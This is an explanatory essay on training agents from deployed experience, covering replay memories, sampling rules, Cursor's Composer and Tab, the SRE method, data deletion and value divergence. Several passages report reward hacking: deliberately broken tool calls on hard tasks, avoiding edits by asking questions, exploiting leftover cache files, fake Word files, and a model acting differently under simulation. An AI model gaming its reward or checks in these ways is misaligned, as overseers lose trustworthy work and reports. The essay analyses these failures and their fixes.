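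Composer is a contrast to replay, because its designers deliberately avoid old data. Tab's designers explain the reason with the policy gradient, the rule for changing a policy's parameters so that it earns more reward:

∇J = E[R(s,a) ∇log π(a|s)]

Here J is the expected reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ is the direction in which to move the parameters. The average, E, has to run over actions chosen by the policy being updated. Each update changes the policy, so the old records are no longer a fair sample of what it does.

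The Composer team adds that off-policy training would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose users complain that the agent's answers are too long. One update on records of those complaints improves the answers by shortening them. If the team trains on the same records ten more times, the answers keep shrinking, because the records don't show how users react to answers that are too short, as fresh data would.

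Cassano calls the live method inefficient because this caution leaves expensive processors idle while Cursor waits for new data. Composer supports the case for learning from deployed experience but provides no evidence that long-term replay works.

### How leaving out records taught the agent to cheat

Composer's training went wrong in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to open files or run programs. The agent sometimes wrote an invalid call, and Cursor originally discarded those examples. Discarding them changed what the agent learned, even though it looked like ordinary data cleaning.

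Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. (Cursor has not disclosed its real rewards.) The honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so on average training makes it less likely. A broken call produces no record, so training never penalizes it. Because probabilities must add up to 1, some of the probability removed from the honest attempt shifts to the broken call. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.8, so on average training makes it more likely. The agent therefore learns to break its calls on just the tasks it would probably fail, which is the pattern Cursor found. The team fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

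A value-learning agent with a replay memory could fail in the same way. If the memory never stores broken calls, their estimated value stays where it started, perhaps at 0, while the estimated value of an honest attempt falls towards −0.6. The agent then picks the broken call because it has the highest estimated value.

In the second failure, Composer learned to ask questions instead of working. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote. When an edit looked risky, asking a clarifying question was safer. Some questions are useful, but because of a flaw in the reward, asking never became the worse option, no matter how many questions the agent had already asked. The share of responses with edits dropped steeply until the team changed the reward.

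Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This works well for Tab because the developer loses nothing when the editor makes no suggestion, whereas someone who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if it does nothing. The second failure also affects how to interpret Cursor's results. The proportion of edits that users keep can rise simply because an agent attempts only the easy ones, so it means little without the number of edits attempted.

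A rule that excludes records is in effect part of the reward, because actions that trigger it avoid bad scores. If the warehouse company drops every docking attempt in which the robot's camera lost the charger, it stops penalising approaches that lose sight of the charger. The company would do better to store those attempts, mark them and give them an explicit reward. If it still has to exclude some records from training, it should count the exclusions by checkpoint and by action, because a sudden rise may mean that the agent has learned to cause them.

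Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more flaws to exploit, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object, whereas a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score. This argument has some merit. Cassano reports that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation, so only real use can show how it behaves with users.

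Cursor's own cases give the argument little support, however. Cursor says it caught the excessive questions through monitoring, and does not credit users' complaints. Monitoring also works in simulation, without any users. While Cursor was training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, automated monitoring tools exposed that the model had recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file and had decompiled Java code to reconstruct another missing piece. The claim that users turn cheating into useful bug reports also assumes that the reward captures what users want, which was untrue in both of Composer's failures. Users will probably expose cheating that immediately spoils their work, but they are much less likely to notice an unnecessary question or a bug that surfaces a month later.

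### Learning from one piece of feedback

Real users also limit how much an agent can learn from each task. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences between the attempts. A developer usually asks once, responds once and moves on, so the agent has only one attempt to learn from.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, built a testbed called DEAL around this limit. It has 3,800 tasks for an agent to learn from in sequence and 400 for testing it afterwards. Half of the test tasks involve AI research, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and half involve office work with spreadsheets and documents. The agent makes one live attempt at each task and receives one score and one comment from a simulated user, which is a larger language model with a hidden marking scheme.

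Self-Rewarded Exploration (SRE) uses the feedback on one live attempt to score further attempts at the same task. Before the live attempt, it saves a snapshot of the files. Once the feedback arrives, a frozen copy of the original model writes a marking scheme based on the task, the attempt and the feedback. The agent then makes seven more attempts in separate copies of the snapshot, without seeing the feedback. The frozen model marks each one three times and takes the median, and the update favours attempts that scored above the group's average.

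SRE adjusts the policy directly and learns no action values. It stores snapshots that let the agent return to an earlier state and try something else, whereas the transitions in a replay memory only record what happened. Snapshots work for files, which are easy to copy, but not for a physical setting such as a warehouse aisle.

The table compares SRE with a frozen agent and three other methods on a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT. EvoSkill and CASCADE keep the parameters frozen and save skills or past cases for the agent to read. REINFORCE++ updates the parameters using only the live attempt. Scores are out of 100.

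| Method | Research: gain while learning | Research: later test | Office: gain while learning | Office: later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 0 | 21.30 | 0 | 40.24 |
| EvoSkill | −1.07 | 26.90 | −6.50 | 40.90 |
| CASCADE | +2.49 | 24.93 | +0.92 | 45.59 |
| REINFORCE++ | +5.63 | 36.95 | −0.44 | 44.54 |
| SRE | +10.66 | 41.22 | +4.54 | 46.81 |

SRE scored highest in every comparison, and on the research tasks it still led when REINFORCE++ received twice as many updates to equalize compute (38.40). On office work, however, CASCADE came within about a point of SRE in the later test without changing any parameters. The extra attempts seem to matter more than the feedback, since a version of SRE that wrote its marking schemes without user feedback, from the task alone, scored 37.39 on research, slightly above REINFORCE++ with full feedback.

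That is encouraging for agents whose users say little, but it places a lot of trust in the model's marking of its own work. Tan and colleagues analyse the risk by splitting each self-assigned score into three parts:

self-assigned score = true score + b + e

The bias b is the same for every attempt at a task, while e is an error specific to one attempt and is at most ε in size. Subtracting the group's average removes b, so general leniency does no harm, but the individual errors remain. If ε is 0.1, an attempt with a true value of 0.5 can tie with one whose true value is 0.7, so the highest-scoring attempt may be up to 2ε worse than the best one. Extra attempts are sure to improve the highest-scoring attempt, on average, only if they improve the best available attempt by more than 2ε.

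In a sample of 100 research tasks, the seven attempts at each task had an average true score of 29.93, and the best of each seven averaged 60.06. Picking the attempt with the highest self-assigned score gave 50.19, so self-scoring captured about two thirds of the possible gain. But the self-assigned scores put roughly one attempt in seven on the wrong side of its group's average, so training reinforced some poor attempts and discouraged some good ones.

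Mixing rewards from the user and the model also caused problems. The model tends to give higher scores than the user, so a good live attempt can look poor next to self-scored ones. This happened in 29 of the 100 tasks when the researchers put both kinds in one group. SRE therefore leaves the live score out of the update, which it can do only because each record includes the source of its reward.

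The marking was fairly robust to bad feedback. In a shorter run of 320 tasks, the agent scored 28.95 even when 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading, compared with 21.30 for the frozen agent. But the version without feedback reached 28.23, so the marking was robust partly because it relied very little on comments. Some bad advice still affected it. For example, one comment contained a mistaken request for a ranking in reverse order, and the error ended up in the marking scheme.

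More seriously, an agent can learn whatever its judge overrates. During development, some agents wrote plain text into a file with a Word extension, and the simulated user gave them partial credit. Tan and colleagues now give missing or invalid files a score of 0 before marking. Cursor reached the same solution for broken tool calls. A frozen judge can't become more lenient during training, but it keeps its original flaws. No real user has yet tested what SRE learns.

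### Personal data and deletion

Records of deployed experience often contain information about people. A coding agent's situation includes a developer's files, which may contain passwords or customers' names, and a warehouse robot's camera films the staff. The extra fields add to the problem, since a time and a robot number may be enough to work out who was on shift. The company can blur faces, replace names with codes and drop details that the learner doesn't need, but it should do so before storage, because stored data gets copied. Under SRE, a single office task leaves behind a snapshot of the user's files, the work from seven further attempts and a marking scheme that draws on the user's comments.

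Replay adds to the problem because its usefulness depends on keeping experience for weeks or months. An on-policy learner such as Composer needs a session only until the next update, so its operator could delete the session within hours without affecting training.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. As with a bad batch, erasing a record doesn't undo the updates it has already caused, and the company can't simply subtract those updates.

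Suppose an estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. A customer's record, with a final reward of 1, moves the estimate to 0.5. Another person's record, with a final reward of 0, then moves it to 0.25. If the customer asks for deletion and the company erases the record, the estimate stays at 0.25. If the company also subtracts the 0.5 that the record originally added, the estimate becomes −0.25. An agent that had never seen the record would have an estimate of 0. Subtraction gives the wrong value because the size of the second update depended on the estimate left by the first.

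In a real agent, bootstrapping and shared parameters spread the influence of the customer's record to many other estimates. This changes how the agent acts, so the record also affects the agent's later experience with other people.

The dependable remedy is again to go back to an earlier checkpoint and retrain on everything except the deleted record. The company needs a log of which records went into which update, and a lot of computing time. At one release every five hours, a three-month-old record could have influenced more than 400 later checkpoints. Even after retraining, some of the remaining records come from an agent that the deleted record had influenced. Methods known as machine unlearning need less computing because they adjust the existing parameters instead, but with approximate versions it is hard for the company to show that no trace of the record remains.

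How much deleting a record protects the person it describes depends on the agent. A driver value like Lyft's averages over so many trips that it reveals almost nothing about one person. A large language model can sometimes repeat a rare string from its training data word for word. If that string is a customer's password, deleting the original record does little to protect them.

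## Choosing what to keep and what to replay

A replay memory has a fixed size, so once it is full, each new record replaces an old one. The company needs a retention rule for what stays in the memory and a sampling rule for how often the robot learns from each record. Either rule can mislead the robot even when every record is accurate.

### What a full memory loses

The usual retention rule is first in, first out, so each new transition replaces the oldest. DQN used this rule with a memory of one million transitions, and *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) notes that most later agents copied both the rule and the size.

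A memory of a million transitions holds about 116 days of experience from one robot that acts every 10 seconds. If 1,000 such robots share the memory, they produce 100 transitions a second and fill it in about 2.8 hours. If a pallet blocks a charger once a week somewhere in the fleet, the memory holds that event for 2.8 of the week's 168 hours, so more than 98% of the time the robots have no record of it to learn from.

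The learner may also never sample the event while its record is in memory. If 100 transitions arrive each second and the learner makes one update a second from 32 random transitions, it uses each transition 0.32 times on average, and about 73% of them (e^−0.32) leave the memory unused.

Reservoir sampling instead keeps a uniform random sample of the agent's whole history. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, describe a simple way to do this: give each transition a random number when it arrives, and keep the ones with the highest numbers. After t transitions, the chance that a memory of size M still holds any particular one is

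P(kept) = min(1, M/t)

whether it arrived yesterday or a year ago. This protects experience that used to be common, such as last December's rush. It doesn't help with events that have always been rare. In a year, the fleet produces about 3.15 billion transitions, so each has roughly a 1 in 3,150 chance of being in the memory. If the blocked charger produces one transition a week, the memory holds an average of 52/3,150, or about 0.017 copies. First in, first out gives the same average (2.8/168).

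A reservoir is also slow to take in new experience, because after a year the latest day fills less than 0.3% of it. Isele and Cosgun therefore keep a small first-in, first-out memory beside the long-term one and train on both. They tested four rules for choosing what the long-term memory keeps: surprising transitions, rewarding transitions, a uniform sample of history, or wide coverage of different situations. On a simulated car that had to learn five kinds of road crossing in turn, the uniform sample prevented forgetting. It was consistently the best rule, including on two other kinds of task. Coverage did better only when the tasks with the least training mattered most. This exception matters for safety because a robot usually has little experience of its most dangerous situations. Surprise did worse than uniform sampling in these tests, although *SuRe* (2025) proposes keeping the most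 surprising text for language models that learn a series of tasks.

The company can guarantee that rare cases are kept and replayed only by protecting them. It can put collisions, near misses and interventions in a separate store, exempt them from deletion and give them a fixed share of every batch. If the store holds 1,000 records and supplies 2 of the 32 records in each batch, the learner replays each one about every eight minutes.

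Replaying protected records that often can distort the value estimates. Suppose a fast approach to the charger ends in a collision once in 100 attempts, with a reward of −1, and otherwise earns 0. Its true value is −0.01. If half the learner's examples of this approach come from a store of collisions, its estimate drifts to about −0.5, and the robot avoids a manoeuvre that is nearly always safe. If the company wants that much caution, it should express it in the reward, where people can see and debate it. To keep the estimate accurate, it can also protect ordinary outcomes of the same approach, or give each protected record less weight in the update.

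### When old records outnumber new ones

Suppose that docking at charger 4 has always earned a reward of 1. The charger then develops a fault, and docking there earns 0. Nothing in the robot's observations reveals the fault. The episode ends at the charger, so the target for the update is just the reward. When 10% of the stored records of this action are new, uniform replay pulls the estimate towards

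0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

although the action is now worth nothing. If docking at another charger is worth 0.5, the robot keeps choosing the broken one until half the records are new. This takes about 1.4 hours with the fleet's memory and 58 days with a single robot's memory of the same size. With a reservoir that already covers a year, it takes another year.

More replay can't solve this problem, because the network receives the same input with conflicting targets. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) identifies the same difficulty in agents that learn several tasks from one memory, where the same action in the same situation can have different rewards.

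The best remedy is to add the missing information, such as a fault code from the charger, to the situation. The network can then learn separate values for working and broken chargers, and the old records become useful again. If no such signal exists, the company can use the time stamps to delete or down-weight records from before the change, but someone has to notice the change first. An age limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing, but it also deletes old records that are still useful, such as those from last December.

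### Replaying surprises more often

Under uniform sampling, each of the N transitions in the memory has a probability of 1/N of filling each place in a batch. Many of them are routine dockings whose outcome the agent already predicts well. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), Schaul, Quan and colleagues introduced a rule that favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors:

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε

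Here δᵢ is the transition's temporal-difference error when the learner last used it, and ε is a small constant that keeps every probability above zero. The exponent α sets the strength of the preference, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling.

Sampling this way changes the average that the estimates settle on, much as the store of collisions did. Schaul and colleagues therefore multiply each update by a correction weight:

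wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β

The learner then divides all the weights by the largest, so that no weight can enlarge an update. Suppose the memory holds four transitions, one with an error of 0.9 and three with errors of 0.1. With α = 1, the learner draws the high-error transition 75% of the time and each of the others about 8% of the time. With β = 1, the high-error transition has a weight of 1/9 and the others have a weight of 1, which offsets its being drawn nine times as often as each of the others.

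The correction doesn't cancel the benefit, because many small steps are safer for a neural network than one large step, as the agent can recompute the error after each. Schaul and colleagues also apply only part of the correction at first. In their main variant, they set α to 0.6 and raise β from 0.4 to 1 by the end of training. An agent that learns throughout its working life has no end of training, so its developers have to decide how much bias to accept permanently.

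On 49 Atari games, a variant that ranks transitions by error raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the gap between random play and a human player. On 57 games, the rule above raised the median score of a stronger version of DQN from 111% to 128%, and the agent learned about twice as fast. These gains came from the same records that uniform sampling would have used.

The rule works less well when outcomes are random. Suppose a worn connector makes docking succeed half the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Once the estimate reaches the correct value of 0.5, every record of this action still has an error of 0.5. With α = 0.6, the learner draws each of these records about ten times as often as a well-learned transition with an error of 0.01, although it has nothing left to learn from them. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the error is a poor guide when rewards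 are noisy, and the Atari games they used are nearly free of randomness. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) adds that noise in the value estimates makes the updates more variable under this rule.

Faulty rewards also attract attention, because they disagree with everything else in the memory. Suppose 99 records of a failed docking correctly show a reward of 0, and a sensor fault gives one a reward of 1. Uniform replay settles at an estimate of 0.01. Prioritised replay with α = 0.6 and no correction settles where the two pulls balance:

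99 × q^1.6 = (1 − q)^1.6

which gives q ≈ 0.05, five times as high. Full correction brings the average back to 0.01, but the learner still spends many of its draws on the faulty record. The company can turn this to its advantage by having someone regularly inspect the most frequently replayed records, since faulty rewards are likely to be among them.

Priorities can also go stale. The learner updates a transition's error only when it draws that transition, so one with a small error on its first draw may leave the memory before it is drawn again, even if the agent could now learn more from it. New transitions enter with the highest priority so that the learner draws each at least once. This works for a single Atari agent, but the fleet's learner draws 32 transitions a second while 100 arrive, so undrawn transitions would keep it from replaying the others.

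### How large should the memory be?

A larger memory preserves more variety but delays the effect of new experience. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, give a formula for the delay. If a full memory holds m transitions and the learner draws one at each step, the probability that it replays a new transition within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

A new transition has a 63% chance of being replayed within 1,000 steps when the memory size m is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance when m is 1,000,000.

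"A Deeper Look at Experience Replay" tested memories of 100 to 1,000,000 transitions on a maze, a simulated moon landing and the Atari game Pong. When the agent kept its values for the maze in a table, the smallest memory worked best. When it used a small neural network instead, it failed completely with a memory of 100, did well with 10,000, and failed to find the best route with 100,000 or more. On the moon landing, the best size was 1,000, and the agent failed to solve the task with the two largest memories. Adding the newest transition to every batch made the agent much less sensitive to memory size, although it helped little in Pong. This change adds almost no computation, and the fleet could adapt it by reserving part of each batch for recent records.

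Zhang and Sutton changed the memory size alone, which changes both the number of records and the age of the oldest one. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, separated these effects. They measured age by the number of updates the learner had made since the agent recorded a transition. For a full memory, the quantities are related by

replay ratio = age of the oldest transition / capacity

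The baseline was Rainbow, an agent that adds four techniques to DQN, including prioritised replay. Its replay memory held one million transitions, and it made one update for every four new transitions, so the oldest transition in memory was 250,000 updates old. The table shows the median change in score from this baseline on 14 Atari games, with three runs per game.

| Age of oldest transition | Capacity 100,000 | Capacity 1 million | Capacity 10 million |
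|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million updates | −74.9% | −77.4% | −54.6% |
| 2.5 million updates | −78.1% | −56.8% | +28.7% |
| 250,000 updates | −70.0% | Baseline | +18.3% |
| 25,000 updates | −31.9% | +16.9% | Not run |

More capacity and fresher data generally helped, but fresher data required collecting more new experience. Every agent made the same number of updates, so one with a lower replay ratio collected more. The agent with 10 million transitions and an oldest age of 250,000 updates collected ten times as much as the baseline. Collecting the extra experience is easy in an emulator, but in a warehouse it would take more robots or more time.

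For a company with a fixed amount of experience, the useful comparison is between agents with the same replay ratio. At the baseline's ratio of 0.25, Rainbow's score fell by 31.9% with a memory capacity of 100,000 and rose by 28.7% with a capacity of 10 million. A larger memory therefore helped Rainbow even though it held older records.

Fedus and colleagues found that a larger replay memory helped Rainbow but not DQN, whose score changed by only 0.1% with ten times the capacity. They traced the difference to n-step returns, which add up the rewards from several recorded steps before relying on a value estimate. DQN benefited from a larger memory once they added n-step returns, and Rainbow stopped benefiting when they removed them. Prioritised replay made little difference, although one might expect it to help the learner find useful records in a larger memory.

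Old data also helped in two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. With a replay memory of 10 million transitions, scores in both games fell sharply when the oldest transition was 250,000 updates old instead of 2.5 million. Agents trained only on data from recent policies did not seem to find the reward.

The two studies disagree about whether a large memory harms a DQN-style agent, perhaps because their networks and tasks differed greatly. Testing several sizes on the task at hand is therefore better than copying the usual one million transitions. Both studies used environments with fixed rules, so an agent in a changing environment may need a smaller memory than the Atari results suggest.

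### Remembering earlier tasks

A small memory of recent experience makes an agent more likely to lose old skills. In catastrophic forgetting, the severe form of Lin's re-learning problem, training on a new task overwrites what the agent learned from an earlier one.

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEAR, a method to prevent agents from forgetting earlier tasks. CLEAR adjusts its policy directly and estimates the state value V(s) instead of learning action values. Half of each batch is new experience, which the agent uses to adapt to the current task, and the other half comes from a memory of all its past tasks.

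In the replayed half, CLEAR weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it, up to a cap. An action whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 gets a weight of 0.2. CLEAR also penalises the network when its action probabilities or value estimates for an old situation move away from those it had at the time, a technique called behavioural cloning. The memory therefore has to store the probabilities of all the available actions, not just the chosen one.

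Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, one at a time in a repeating cycle. The table gives the average reward over all of training, which depends on both how fast the agents learned and how much they forgot.

| Training method | Exploring | Collecting objects | Using keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
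| CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without behavioural cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replayed experience only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
| CLEAR with a memory of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

CLEAR removed most of the forgetting caused by learning the tasks in sequence, without any signal of when the task changed. This held even when the reservoir kept only 5 million of 900 million frames, although some forgetting returned. The agent also needed to learn directly from new experience. When it learned only from replay, it learned a new task more slowly the later that task appeared, because the new records made up a smaller share of the memory.

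This is strong evidence that replay can preserve skills when old tasks return. With the broken charger, however, the robot needs to forget, and behavioural cloning would hold it to its old choice for as long as the memory contained records of that choice. Rolnick and colleagues recognise that preventing forgetting can do harm, for example when the available actions change, and suggest that agents may need to forget selectively. A warehouse robot should probably keep its skill at steering around people and lose its habit of visiting charger 4, but it can't tell from the memory which to keep without a label or a change in reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes the related point that rehearsal protects only what the stored experience preserves from earlier learning.

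### Compressing old experience

Reservoir sampling can also fail when it keeps single transitions, because it may drop a transition that another one's update depends on. In the earlier example with situations A and B, suppose the memory keeps the step from A to B but drops the step from B to the goal. Every update of Q(A) still uses Q(B), but no update corrects Q(B). If the network assigns B a wrong value, replay copies the error to A.

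Panahi and colleagues call these unanchored targets. To show the effect, they trained networks to estimate values in a simulated game called Pinball, first on 1,000 transitions from a fixed policy and then on a subset of about 100. The value estimates diverged when the subset consisted of isolated steps.

Their method, Endpoint Replay, keeps a small memory of recent transitions and compresses older ones into a chain. Each link covers up to ten steps and stores the first situation and action, the total discounted reward, and the situation and action at the end:

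target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰Q(s₁₀,a₁₀)

The next link starts from s₁₀ and a₁₀, so the memory always contains a record that can correct the estimate at the end of the previous link. The Pinball networks learned accurate values when chained links replaced isolated steps.

On 12 Atari games, Endpoint Replay with 100,000 records did slightly better overall than a standard memory of one million. It did better on six games, equally well on one and slightly worse on five. With 20,000 records, it did slightly worse overall but at least as well on five games. Reservoir sampling of single transitions did poorly at both sizes. CLEAR's reservoir may have avoided this problem because it kept or discarded whole sequences of steps. A company that samples its history at random should therefore probably keep whole docking attempts.

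Compression can make value estimates too high in unpredictable settings. Rewards collected by an older, worse policy make the estimates too low, so Endpoint Replay gives more weight to outcomes above the estimate than to those below it. This helps when better actions produced the better outcomes, but the update gives the same extra weight to outcomes that were better by luck. If an action earns 0 or 1 with equal probability and the rule gives 80% of the weight to outcomes above the estimate, the estimate settles at 0.8 instead of 0.5. Panahi and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy when the world is deterministic, and they advise against using it where outcomes are highly random, which probably includes a busy warehouse aisle.

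### Replay for language models

Developers of language models have recently adapted these rules to models whose policies change much faster. The studies below all cover training before release, mostly on puzzles, mathematics and search tasks with automatic scoring. Their methods don't learn action values, so their age limits for stored experience don't transfer directly to a Q-learning robot.

Each update can alter a large model's probabilities considerably, and old records then lose much of their statistical value. If ρ is the ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, then n old answers are worth about

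n / (1 + Var(ρ))

fresh ones. When the policies match, every ratio is 1 and nothing is lost. If half the ratios are 0 and half are 2, the variance is 1, and 100 old answers are worth only 50 new ones.

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, respond by making priorities decay with age:

pᵢ = (|rᵢ| + ε) × exp(−age/τ)

With a decay constant of τ = 500, a record's priority halves about every 347 training steps. On a search task, peak accuracy was 50.8% without replay, 33.6% with prioritised replay but no decay, and 74.2% with prioritised replay and decay. Prioritised replay with decay also had the best peak score on all seven main tasks. But on a box-pushing puzzle, replay worked well with τ = 500 and failed completely with τ = 1,500, so developers have to tune the decay for each task.

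These results provide little evidence about Schaul and colleagues' original rule, because the priority here is the size of the reward, which never changes after collection, while the temporal-difference error used in the original rule shrinks as the agent learns from the record. Ma and colleagues also did not test uniform sampling with the same decay, so favoring recent records could by itself account for much of the gain.

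A simpler option is a hard age limit. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) delete every stored answer after 10 training steps. Like SRE, their method compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. Replay favours answers whose scores differ most from that average, such as a rare correct solution to a hard problem. Each batch contains all its fresh answers plus at most half as many old ones.

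Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These gains are small, and the largest is within the variation between training runs. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. The tests of the age limit are more informative, although each setting had only one run. Accuracy was 16.49% with a limit of 1 step, 16.58% with 10 and 15.28% with 60. In another test, fresh and old answers shared one pool, so old ones could displace fresh ones. The largest model's accuracy was then 23.54%, compared with 26.71% without replay. CLEAR also depended on a guaranteed share of new experience, so reserving such a share is the best-supported lesson for other kinds of agent.

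Age is only a rough guide to how much a policy has changed. Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, measure the change directly. They run each stored answer through the current model, compare the log-probability of every word or word fragment with its original value, and average the squared differences. If the average exceeds a threshold, they exclude that answer and all others to the same question from replay. Among the remaining groups of answers, the method gives priority to those with the most room to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. It beat ordinary replay on mathematics, but on search tasks the average scores were almost the same, at 0.358 against 0.355. The check detects only changes in the policy, so it would miss a change in the world such as the broken charger.

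Developers can also store the task and discard the old attempt. *Buffer Matters* (2026), by Wan, Wang and colleagues, reuses good answers only from the last three training steps, but keeps questions the model failed and periodically has the current model retry them. A warehouse could similarly record the starting positions of failed dockings and have the robot retry them during quiet hours. The new attempts would reflect the current policy and the current state of the charger. Retrying tasks is slower than replay and would be unacceptable for failures that could hurt someone.

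### Comparing the choices

The company will probably need to combine these rules, for example by drawing most of each batch from recent memory and the rest from older docking attempts and a small protected store. It can also look for stored cases that resemble the robots' latest failures. It should log the age and source of the records in each batch, because many of the symptoms below are hard to diagnose from the robots' behaviour alone.

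| Choice | Main advantage | Symptom when it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | Simple, and clears out old conditions automatically | The robot repeats rare mistakes or loses seasonal skills |
| Reservoir sampling | Preserves tasks that were once common | The robot responds to a lasting change weeks or months late |
| Protected store | Guarantees that rare, serious cases remain available | The robot becomes too cautious, or handles the stored cases well and similar new ones badly |
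| Compressed chains | Cover a long history in little space | The robot prefers actions that succeeded by luck |
| Large memory | More variety, and keeps rare rewards | New experience has little effect |
| Small memory | New experience takes effect quickly | Performance swings with the latest conditions |
| Uniform sampling | Keeps outcomes in the proportions in which the memory holds them | Learning is slow because most draws are routine |
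| Priority by temporal-difference error | Learns faster from informative records | The same noisy or faulty records keep reappearing in batches |
| Age limit or decay | Limits the influence of outdated records without anyone having to spot a change | Old skills fade, or too few records remain to be worth replaying |
| Guaranteed share of new experience | Keeps the agent responsive as the memory grows | Old skills fade if the share is too large |

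## Updating value estimates from old data

The learner uses each batch of records it draws to improve its value estimates. Because these estimates share a network's parameters, correcting one estimate can introduce errors into other estimates that later corrections depend on.

### One update, step by step

A typical value-learning agent with a replay memory keeps two copies of its network. The main network learns from every batch, while the target network follows it slowly and supplies the targets. One update runs as follows:

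1. The learner draws a batch, say 32 transitions, from the memory.
2. For each transition, it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′,a′), where Q⁻ is the target network's estimate. If the episode ended, y = r.
3. It changes the main network's parameters by a small step that lowers the average of (y − Q(s,a))² over the batch.
4. It adjusts the policy. A robot that chooses from a short list of actions needs no separate step, because it simply takes the action with the highest estimate. A robot that chooses a steering angle can't compare every possible angle, so a second network learns to pick angles with high estimates, and its choice replaces the maximum in the target.
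5. It moves the target network, either by copying the main network at intervals or by blending in a little of it each time: θ⁻ ← ρθ⁻ + (1 − ρ)θ.

Here θ are the main network's parameters and θ⁻ are the target network's. With ρ = 0.995, θ⁻ moves halfway to θ in about 138 updates if θ stays fixed.

Each step guards against a particular failure. Random batches keep the network from fitting too closely to the latest moments. The end-of-episode rule keeps the value of the next job out of the estimate for docking. Small updates limit the damage from one odd batch, and gradual policy changes keep the robot from jumping to a new steering angle because of a single bad estimate. The target network holds the targets fixed for a while. Raising the estimate for one moment usually raises the estimate for the next, similar moment too, and without the target network this would also raise the first moment's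 target.

### How value estimates can run away

In the worst case, raising an estimate also raises the target it is updated towards, and the estimates grow without limit. This can happen when a learner combines function approximation (a network or formula that generalises across situations), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad.

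According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are safe together. TD-Gammon used a network and bootstrapped, but it learned from its own current play. Most language models trained by reinforcement learning avoid combining all three because their training seldom uses bootstrapping. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes value-based and bootstrapping methods as largely unexplored for language models. A Q-learning robot with a replay memory combines all three.

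*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from earlier work that has only one parameter, w. The agent values situation A at w and situation B at 2w. It moves from A to B and then stays in B for a long time. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of w is 0.

Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 0.1, and w starts at 1. The target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the update adds 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.08 to w. This moves A's estimate closer to its target, but it also raises B's estimate from 2 to 2.16, which raises the next target to 1.944. Each such update multiplies w by 1.08, so w reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates.

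Updates from B shrink w, because B's target of 1.8w is below its estimate of 2w. Each one multiplies w by 0.96. An on-policy agent spends most of its time in B, so it makes many of these updates for each one from A, and w shrinks to 0. If the learner replays A and B equally often, w grows by about 3.7% per pair of updates. A replay memory can overrepresent A in this way by dropping B's records, much as in the experiment where Panahi and colleagues kept only isolated steps, or by giving A's records a higher priority.

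A target network slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Suppose the learner replays only A. Its target stays at 1.8 until the next copy, so w settles at 1.8, then at 3.24 after the copy. After ten copies, w would be heading for several hundred. But a more flexible formula can help. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable parameter to the example, the values shot up and then came back down to 0.

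They then measured how often real networks behave like this. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as "soft divergence" if an estimate exceeded that limit.

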